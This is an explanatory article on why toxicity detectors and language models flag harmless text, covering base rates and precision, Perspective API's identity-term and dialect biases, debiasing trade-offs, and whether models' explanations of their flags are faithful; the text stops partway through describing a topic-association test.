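# False alarms in toxicity detection and the faithfulness of models' own explanations

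## What is a false alarm, and what is a faithful explanation?

A toxicity detector is a system that automatically labels or scores text as rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use detectors to screen comments, social scientists use them to measure how people talk online, and AI developers use them to filter training text for language models. Detectors miss some abuse, and they also flag some text that people judge harmless. The second kind of error is called a false positive, or false alarm.

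"Yes you are." is one such text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, judged the comment toxic when it stood alone. The comment contains no insult or swear word. It might be hostile after a quarrel, but it would be kind as a reply to "I don't think I'm good enough for this job". This raises the questions of why the model flagged it and whether the model, if asked for its reasons, would describe what produced the flag.

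### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Whether a flag is an error depends on what the detector is supposed to find, and researchers disagree about that. The most influential definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the people who labelled the service's training data could mark a comment as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect on readers, whereas the public definition requires both.

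Definitions of toxicity differ on whether swearing counts. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reproduces the guidelines of the MuTox dataset, which count profanity and pornographic language as toxic alongside hate speech and bullying. "Holy shit, congratulations!" would probably be toxic under those guidelines but probably not under Jigsaw's definition. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reserves the label for explicit aggression towards others, so swearing alone does not qualify.

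Hate speech, unlike toxicity, needs a target that the speaker attacks for who they are. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. The same page adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. "You are an idiot" is toxic on most accounts but is not hate speech, since, as *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes, an attack on an individual need not concern that person's identity. Hate speech can also be free of rude words, as when someone calmly proposes to deport everyone of a given origin.

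"Offensive language" is the least consistently used of these terms. Some researchers use it to cover everything above, and others use it for what remains after excluding hate speech. *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares several datasets' definitions, and one of them defines "offensive" as the rudeness, disrespect or toxicity of a post, which makes toxicity part of the meaning of offensiveness. An offensive term, by contrast, is a slur, an insult or a profanity, regardless of the writer's purpose in using it.

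An early experiment by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, shows how much the distinction matters in practice. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech, and had at least three people label each one as hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. By majority vote, only 5% were hate speech and 76% were merely offensive. A detector that treated every lexicon word as hate would therefore have wrongly flagged about 19 in 20 of these tweets.

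For the same reason, "benign" is always relative to a dataset. It means that the dataset's human annotators labelled a text as not toxic, not offensive or not hateful, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues draw their benign comments from three datasets, one for each of these different criteria, and merge the labels under the single word "toxic". They regard the criteria as conceptually aligned, but a rude comment that attacks no protected group can count as benign in the hate-speech dataset. If a model calls that comment toxic, the result counts as a false positive, even though many readers would agree with the model.

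### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier, such as Perspective, is a model fitted to human-labelled examples. It returns a label or a score without explaining why.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that is given the comment and an instruction. Wang and colleagues asked the model whether the comment was toxic, yes or no, and in another version asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

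A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a language model fine-tuned to check text against a safety policy. Hartmann and colleagues observe that because the policy is in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition.

When a detector returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind its models, says the toxicity score is based on how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. Talk, a commenting system for publishers, sets its threshold at 0.8 by default, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment exceeds the threshold, Talk warns the commenter and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it until a human moderator reviews it.

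Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set of comments, half toxic and half not, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real stream of comments has that balance. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also found that researchers often turned scores into labels with ad hoc thresholds, such as 0.7, and often did not report them. With a higher threshold, there are fewer false alarms but more missed abuse.

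### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe these errors. *Recall* is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign texts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. A false positive rate of 5% means that 5% of benign texts are flagged, not that 5% of flags are wrong. Benign texts usually far outnumber flags, so the share of flags that are wrong is usually much higher than 5%.

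Take 10,000 comments of which 5% are toxic, and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 450 of the 500 toxic comments. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 benign ones, which is 475. Of its 925 flags, more than half are wrong. In general, where the base rate is the share of all texts that are toxic:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

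Davidson and colleagues' classifier behaved almost exactly like this. It wrongly labelled about 5% of the merely offensive tweets as hate speech, which they reasonably counted as a success. But offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by about fifteen to one, and precision for the hate class was only 0.44, compared with 0.91 for all three classes together. They also fitted the final model to the same tweets it then labelled, so these figures may overstate its performance.

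The base rate does a great deal of work here, and test datasets tend to get it wrong. *NaijaHate* (2024) puts the hateful share at 31% in English hate-speech datasets and at 0.16% in a representative sample of Nigerian Twitter. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had annotators label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. The same imaginary detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, fares very differently at each level:

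| Share of the 10,000 comments that is toxic or hateful | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (typical test dataset) | 2,790 | 345 | 89% |
| 5% (worked example) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 0.29% (one day of Twitter) | 26 | 499 | 5% |

Raising precision back to 50% in the bottom row would require a false positive rate of about 0.26%, or one false alarm per 380 benign tweets. Toxicity in Jigsaw's broad sense is surely more common than hate speech, so a detector of mere rudeness could reach the same precision with a higher false positive rate.

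The table also holds the false positive rate fixed, which is too pessimistic. Researchers often build test datasets by searching for offensive terms, so the benign items in them look much more like abuse than most everyday tweets do. Classifiers should therefore raise fewer false alarms per benign tweet in real use, but Tonneau and colleagues' measurements suggest that precision is still low. None of their trained classifiers had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. They also prompted GPT-5.1 with a definition of hate speech and an explicit instruction to leave out merely offensive posts, and it reached high recall only at very low precision. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 for the best French classifier, 0.11 for the best English one and 0.02 for the best Turkish one. The English figure is rough because it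 is based on just 58 hateful tweets. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on tweets from the same day, concludes that standard academic datasets substantially overestimate how well detectors work in real use.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a tweet is flagged. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A moderator who read the top 320 of 10,000 tweets would find around 14 of the 29 hateful ones. That is poor precision, but far better than reading 320 tweets at random. Having software delete all 320 unread would be indefensible, because most of them are not hateful.

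### Convincing and faithful

None of these rates shows why a detector flagged a particular comment. People use explanations for that, and these come in several forms. The oldest is highlighting, in which some method weights each word by its contribution to the verdict and displays the weights as a heat-map. This works even for trained classifiers, which produce no prose. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that highlighting is fundamentally limited for texts whose toxicity does not sit in particular words. A moderator would also learn little from seeing "you" highlighted in "Yes you are."

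Language models can instead give a rationale, which states reasons in words. The model generates a post-hoc rationale after the verdict is fixed, so the rationale cannot have caused the verdict and can at best describe what did. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model generates before the verdict, so it could have influenced the verdict, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

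Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. It will produce text that sounds right, but nothing in the training makes that text match what the model did.

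Suppose a detector flags every comment that contains the word "clown" and no others. It flags "Only a clown would vote for you", and when a user asks why, it answers that the comment belittles another person. This answer is convincing and describes the comment correctly, but it isn't the reason the detector flagged it. If "clown" is replaced with "fool", the comment is still belittling, but the detector no longer flags it. (A controlled change like this is called a counterfactual edit, and many tests of faithfulness rely on it.) The detector also flags "We hired a clown for my daughter's party", which is a false alarm. The faithful explanation in both cases would be "this comment contains the word 'clown'". That is a weak justification for a flag, but it is what an engineer would need to know to fix the false alarms.

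Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, because a person who could already tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heat-maps that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though every heat-map misdescribed the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "interpretable by design" as a claim to verify. They had older techniques in mind, but chains of thought need the same testing because they too appear to show the model's reasoning.

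Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a critic who looks long enough will find an input where it diverges from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is unhelpful, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A less crude detector might react to "clown" in 95 of 100 flagged comments and to something else in the other five. "It contains the word 'clown'" would then explain most of those flags well but be wrong for the rest.

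When a detector correctly flags an insult, a rationale that points to the insult accurately describes the text and may also describe why the model flagged it. In a false alarm, the comment is benign by the human labels, so there is nothing toxic to point to. A faithful explanation would then often reveal an error, such as a reaction to one word or an assumption about who was speaking. A rationale that makes the flag on "Yes you are." sound reasonable may only make the mistake harder to notice.

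## Why do trained toxicity classifiers flag harmless text?

Perspective API is the best-documented case of a trained classifier raising false alarms, partly because Jigsaw published so much about its faults. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the service's closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Most of the key experiments on such classifiers date from 2017 to 2021. Their results describe old models, but developers still use the data those models were trained on.

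### How a word becomes evidence of toxicity

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each with a human label of toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Other identity terms varied a lot:

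| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The ratio also measures how many times more likely a comment containing the term is to be toxic than the average comment. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

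During training, a classifier scores a comment, compares the score with the human label, and adjusts its weights to narrow the gap. A toxic comment containing "gay" raises the weight of that word, and a benign one lowers it. Because most comments with the word are toxic, compared with only about a tenth of the rest, the weight rises overall. A classifier given only whether "gay" was present would do best to score comments with the word 0.58 and all others 0.09. A real classifier also uses the other words, but in "I am a gay man" they are weak evidence either way, so "gay" largely determines the score.

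This is a spurious correlation, because the word and the label occur together in the training data but the word doesn't make a comment toxic. Jigsaw's network could in principle have learned to distinguish "gay" in an insult from "gay" in a self-description. Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few benign examples of the word to learn from, so ignoring the context barely increased its training error. *SS-BERT* (2021) summarises earlier work which found that a classifier based on BERT, a larger language model that processes a whole sentence at once, also gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

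Trained toxicity classifiers can flag harmless text because it contains an identity word. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers judged "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Only the identity word differs between the two sentences, so it must be responsible for the change.

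### Adding harmless examples

To measure the bias across many terms, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into sentence templates and generated 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is benign whatever the term, and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" is always toxic. A fair classifier should therefore have the same false positive rate (FPR) for every term. They added up the departures from that ideal:

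false positive equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPR of sentences containing t|

A value of zero means the classifier treats all terms alike. A classifier that flagged everything would also score zero, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms. They assumed that encyclopaedia text was benign, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. They balanced the additions by length as well as by term because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the original data and a third on the original data plus 4,620 random passages.

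The equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages but rose to 77.72 with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the extra data. Fifty-odd rates between 0 and 1 cannot differ by 74 in total, so the sums presumably run over the ten training runs or count percentage points, and the relative change is more reliable than the absolute values. Accuracy barely changed, with AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random benign one, going from 0.960 to 0.959. The improvement required less than 4% more training data, but more than two thirds of the unevenness remained.

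Jigsaw then used the method in Perspective itself. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of the toxicity model with the sixth. One of its measures is the probability that a benign text mentioning a group scores lower for toxicity than a toxic text that does not mention it. On template sentences with "homosexual", this probability was 0.43 for the first version, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.91 for the sixth. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

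The improvement was smaller on real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments with human toxicity labels and had people mark which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. The new version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the benign text, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for those about Black and Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no benign examples for those groups.

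The same collection shows why the shortcut is so persistent. Annotators labelled 8% of all comments toxic but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier that reacts to such mentions therefore gains some accuracy overall, but it becomes more likely to flag the 72% of these comments that are benign.

### When a dialect becomes the cue

Classifiers can also use dialect as a shortcut. Perspective once scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, though the second sentence is an ordinary way to say the first in African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and look for the cause in the labels. They used vocabulary to estimate the dialect of tweets in two widely used datasets. In one of them, 25,000 tweets that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues published in 2017, the estimated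 probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive".

A classifier trained on those tweets learned the association and exaggerated it. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3%. These figures imply that annotators had labelled at most about one in eight of the African American English tweets non-offensive. Calling nearly everything in the dialect offensive would therefore give high accuracy on this dataset but many false alarms in ordinary conversation.

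Part of the imbalance came from how researchers collected the tweets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out that some terms in the hate-speech lexicon used for the search are common in African American English, so the search returned too many tweets in that dialect.

The annotators also contributed to the false alarms. Sap and colleagues gave crowdworkers, about three quarters of them white, a sample of 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The share fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. Workers were also told that certain words are harmless in the dialect, so some of the drop may be compliance with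 the instructions. But the experiment shows that a tweet's label can depend on what annotators know about its author, and annotators doing the usual labelling task were told nothing about the author. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unknown how much this would reduce false alarms.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested whether the problem was limited to one dataset. They trained simple word-counting classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. All five classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often in at least one category. The one trained on the 2017 data classified 17% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the figures may include correct flags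 as well as false alarms, and more swearing in one group could produce the same gap.

To allow for this, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed, which suggests that vocabulary explains much of the difference. But some gaps remained. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, had labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still labelled Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

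Recent evidence is more limited. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on data released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, respectively. Ghimire used a model to infer the dialects and assumed that every tweet was benign, so the result shows that a gap in scores persists but not how much of it is error.

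### What Perspective's design added

Some causes of false alarms lay in how Jigsaw built and ran Perspective, so balanced training data would not have removed them. Hartmann and colleagues identified several of these causes in a review of 241 papers that use or study the service.

Perspective scored each text without information about the sender, the target or the earlier conversation. It therefore gave a friend's teasing and a stranger's insult the same score if the words were the same, and it could not use the speaker's identity or purpose to recognise a reclaimed slur or counterspeech. It also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention.

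The mismatch between Jigsaw's published definition and its labelling rules could also cause false alarms. If a courteous comment on abortion would drive many readers out of a discussion, annotators could label it toxic for that reason alone. A classifier that flags it may be reproducing its training labels perfectly, but the flag is still a false alarm by the published definition. More training on the same labels would reinforce the error.

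Jigsaw normalised scores against a set of comments that was half toxic. This did not change which comments scored highest, but it could lead users to overestimate the chance that a comment was toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 was an accurate probability on that set, meaning odds of 4 to 1 that the comment was toxic. In a stream where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Borkan and colleagues' collection, the odds fall to 4 × 8/92, or about 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of 26%.

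Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring older material, including RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic language. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The retraining may well have removed thousands of false alarms, but without new human labels, researchers cannot tell whether the model raises fewer false alarms or misses more abuse. The retraining also disrupted comparisons between studies. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the language models in HELM, a widely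 used benchmark, the models' ranking changed.

Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases, such as its over-flagging of African American English. But because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, nobody outside the company can tell whether that bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### One tool to label, filter and grade

Perspective's errors could affect language models as well as the people whose comments a filter holds back, because AI developers used its scores at several stages of building those models. Of the papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

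If Perspective gives a high score to a gay man's blog post about his wedding, a developer who filters training text by that score will delete the post. Enough of these deletions leave the language model with fewer ordinary examples of how gay people write about their lives. If the developer then uses Perspective to grade the finished model, any harmless sentence it produces about a gay wedding may count against it, while a model that avoids the subject gets a better grade. The test cannot reveal the filter's mistake because both use Perspective's scores.

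Researchers also used Perspective scores to label training data for new classifiers, often by calling everything above some cut-off toxic, and then judged those classifiers by their agreement with Perspective. A new classifier that correctly labelled "I am a gay man" harmless would score lower if Perspective had flagged the sentence as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues support this account with documented uses at each stage and with earlier findings that filtering disproportionately removes minority dialects and LGBTQ content. They did not measure how much of an error at one stage carries over to the next, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. Independent human labels at any stage would weaken the loop.

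Perspective will remain influential after its closure. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which includes toxic-bert, was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying the system. They recommend using the scores only for historical comparison, because new work that treated them as correct labels would restart the loop.

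### Relevant but not sufficient

Identity words are a relatively simple case, because a group's name alone should not count as toxic. Other cues are legitimate evidence of toxicity, but the classifier wrongly treats them as conclusive. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) call this mistake false global sufficiency in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the concept is present. Calling a group disgusting is often hateful, so a detector should notice it, but "You have to stop calling them disgusting" contains the same concept and is not hateful.

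They tested three public classifiers on 140 hateful sentences and 140 non-hateful ones that all described a protected group in very negative terms. For each classifier they computed accuracy at every possible threshold, averaged it, and subtracted the result from 1. With equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful sentences, this simplifies to

false sufficiency = (1 − gap) ÷ 2

where the gap is the average score of the hateful sentences minus that of the non-hateful ones. Perfect separation gives 0, and no separation gives 0.5. The classifier trained on TweetEval, a collection of Twitter datasets, scored 0.50, so on average it did not distinguish an insult from an objection to the insult at all. Two classifiers trained on Jigsaw data scored 0.40 and 0.41, which corresponds to gaps of only 0.20 and 0.18.

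Writing such paired sentences takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also looked inside the classifiers. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers fed in short sentences that expressed the concept, along with random tweets, and found the direction in this space of numbers that best separated the two. They then calculated how a small push in that direction would change the scores of 2,000 ordinary tweets. For the TweetEval classifier, the push raised every tweet's score, with an average effect of 0.15 compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For one of the Jigsaw-trained classifiers, it also raised every score, but by no more than random concepts did. That classifier had learned that the concept was relevant, but the concept overrode other information less than it did in the TweetEval classifier.

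This test estimates how strongly a broad idea, however it is worded, affects the toxicity score, which a list of false alarms cannot do. It also offers a way to explain a classifier without asking it for written reasons. But the test works only for concepts that someone thinks to check, its numbers are meaningful only for comparing classifiers, and it requires access to a model's internals, which Jigsaw never gave to Perspective's users.

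### What other fixes cost

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, avoided having to find more benign text by reweighting existing training examples so that identity terms no longer predicted the label. They report less bias without a significant loss of performance on other text. Their method still needs a list of identity terms in advance, so it does not protect groups missing from the list.

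Garg and colleagues propose, among other approaches, hiding identity words from the classifier. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" would then get the same score. But a stereotype that insults one group would also get the same score when the sentence names another group, for which it means nothing. *SS-BERT* describes another approach, which leaves the words visible but penalises the classifier during training for giving them too much importance.

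Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, report the trade-off between false alarms and missed toxic comments most clearly. They trained BERT to identify the toxic words in a comment as well as to judge the whole comment. They used a deliberately hard test set, in which many benign comments contained words common in abuse, as in "Don't take the bait of the troll". An ordinary BERT classifier flagged 32.6% of the benign comments, and the new version flagged 12.1%. However, the new version missed 9.7% of the toxic comments, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one. Per 1,000 comments of each kind, that is 205 fewer false alarms and 57 more misses, which many moderators would accept but a site for children might not.

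The improved classifier still relied on shortcuts. It treated adjectives such as "lazy" and "incompetent" as strong signs of toxicity regardless of what they described. In a comment that misspelled "magnificent" as "magnificient", it gave the fragment "nt" a toxicity score of 0.98, probably because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end the same way.

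## Why do language models flag comments without offensive words?

General-purpose language models were trained on far more text than Jigsaw's classifiers and can apply a definition written into the prompt, so they should be better at recognising a harmless use of a harsh word. They still raise false alarms, many of them on comments without offensive words, such as "Yes you are." Researchers have tested whether models associate certain topics, especially politics, with toxicity, and whether they treat comments addressed to another person as attacks. The evidence for the second explanation is much stronger.

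### How far offensive words explain the flags

Offensive words cause some of the false alarms. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-4 Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and had it rate 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic according to human raters. Two coders then read 100 of GPT-4's false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. They attributed 34% to bad language, including slurs and swearing in neutral or friendly comments. (The text counts stereotypes in this figure, but the accompanying table lists them separately, at 8%.) In 28% of cases, the coders agreed with GPT-4 rather than with the original raters. In 47%, they found that GPT-4 had treated the person a comment was about as its target, so this category must overlap with the others. For example, GPT-4 flagged "Not the players bro.. Buh foolish coach" because the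 coach would find it hurtful, although he wasn't part of the conversation.

Sorting errors in this way can only suggest their causes. A coder who sees a swear word in a flagged comment will tend to attribute the flag to that word, but GPT-4 might have flagged the comment without it. A counterfactual edit, which means changing the word and running GPT-4 on the comment again, can show whether the word caused the flag.

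In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) asked open versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma whether sentences from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, were hate speech. They showed the models each sentence first as written and then with the swear word replaced by a blank placeholder. Some sentences contained only harmless swearing, such as "The fucking train is late again". Hiding the swear word sharply raised the models' accuracy on these sentences, often to nearly perfect, so the word itself had caused most of the false alarms.

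They also ran the test in reverse by adding a swear word to the end of sentences that had none. The models then flagged many more of the non-hateful sentences, and the larger models worsened more than the smaller ones. These results are harder to interpret because an added swear word can change what a sentence means. To take an invented example, "A refugee family has moved in next door" sounds hostile when followed by "Fuck", so some of the new flags may be reasonable.

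Ye and colleagues also tested language models on REACT, a multilingual dataset. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the models wrongly flagged 8% to 23% of non-hateful texts with swearing, compared with 2% to 4% of those without. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, had the joint highest rate, at 23%. These results don't support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Llama Guard 3 is the least affected by swearing because of its safety training. Pairs of human annotators agreed on only 86% of the non-hateful texts with swearing, so people would also dispute some of the models' errors.

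### Counting false alarms without offensive words

Wang and colleagues asked how many false alarms remain when comments contain no offensive terms. They took benign comments from Civil Comments (news sites), SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) and IsHate (several platforms). A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the comments by whether they contained an explicit insult, slur or profanity. The researchers then gave the larger GPT-4o both the yes/no question and the 1-to-5 rating prompt, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag.

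| Benign comments | Number | Flagged with yes/no question | Flagged with rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, with offensive terms | 1,381 | 674 (48.8%) | 241 (17.5%) |
| Civil Comments, without | 28,619 | 1,589 (5.6%) | 261 (0.9%) |
| SBIC, with offensive terms | 6,462 | 2,315 (35.8%) | 1,165 (18.0%) |
| SBIC, without | 23,457 | 1,686 (7.2%) | 556 (2.4%) |
| IsHate, with offensive terms | 4,264 | 3,122 (73.2%) | 2,418 (56.7%) |
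| IsHate, without | 13,605 | 1,080 (7.9%) | 412 (3.0%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that comments without offensive terms account for roughly half of all false positives, whether the model is asked a yes/no question or asked for a rating, but their counts vary more than that suggests. With the yes/no question, these comments make up 70% of the false positives in Civil Comments, 42% in SBIC and 26% in IsHate. With the rating, the shares are 52%, 32% and 15%. Pooling the three datasets gives 42% for the yes/no question and only 24% for the rating. A looser threshold raises the shares again. If a rating of 3 also counts as a flag, the share in Civil Comments is 81%.

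Much of the variation comes from how often benign comments contain offensive terms. In every dataset, an offensive term made GPT-4o between five and nine times as likely to flag a benign comment when it was asked the yes/no question. But only 5% of the benign comments in Civil Comments contain such a term, compared with 24% in IsHate. On a site whose comments resemble Civil Comments, eliminating GPT-4o's sensitivity to offensive terms would remove only 30% of its false alarms.

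GPT-4o-mini sorted some comments incorrectly. For example, it put "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016" among the comments without offensive terms, although "knuckle dragging" is an insult. But such mistakes can't explain most of the result. If GPT-4o flags comments with overlooked terms at the same 49% rate as those with recognised ones, GPT-4o-mini would have had to overlook offensive terms in about 1,600 comments to account for even half of the 1,589 false alarms in Civil Comments. That is more than the 1,381 comments in which it found any.

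Wang and colleagues also tested three GPT models, two Claude models, and six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on Civil Comments. All eleven flagged benign comments more often when the comments contained offensive terms. Commercial models had lower false positive rates than open ones, and larger models generally had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family.

They take this to mean that larger models are less over-sensitive. But they tested only benign comments, and a model can get a low false positive rate by hardly ever flagging anything. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark that measures both kinds of error, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed only 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% but missed 54%.

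### Does an imagined topic trigger the flag?

A comment of a few words leaves out who is speaking, to whom and about what. Wang and colleagues suspected that models fill in this context with certain topics, which then make the comment seem toxic. When asked directly, GPT gave vague, formulaic reasons for its false positives, so the researchers devised an indirect test called Topic Association Analysis.

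Wang and colleagues first collected false positives from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, keeping only comments with fewer than ten words and no offensive terms. They aimed for 5,000 per model, but GPT-4 Turbo produced only 1,210. They then asked each model who was most likely to have made each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo's answer was "a participant in a heated online forum debate responding to another user's argument". The prompt for this step did not mention toxicity, and Wang and colleagues treat the answer only as a sign of what the model associates with the comment, not as an explanation of the flag.

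Next, they ran software over the imagined scenarios to find recurring topics, which produced 17, including debate, politics, conspiracy and workplace. They added eight topics of their own about race, gender and political party. A separate model turned each topic, comment and scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The relevance of a topic to a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is higher when the two are closer in meaning. For each comment and topic, they calculated

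gap = relevance of the topic to the scenario − relevance of the topic to the comment

A positive gap means that the topic is more prominent in the scenario than in the comment itself. In "Silence would suit you better", the topic of debate might have a relevance of 0.2 to the comment and 0.6 to the scenario, giving a gap of 0.4. (These numbers are invented, as are those below.) Two further formulas combine the gaps from all the comments:

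amplification index = share of gaps above zero − share of gaps below zero

contrast = index for false positives − index for benign comments that the model correctly passed

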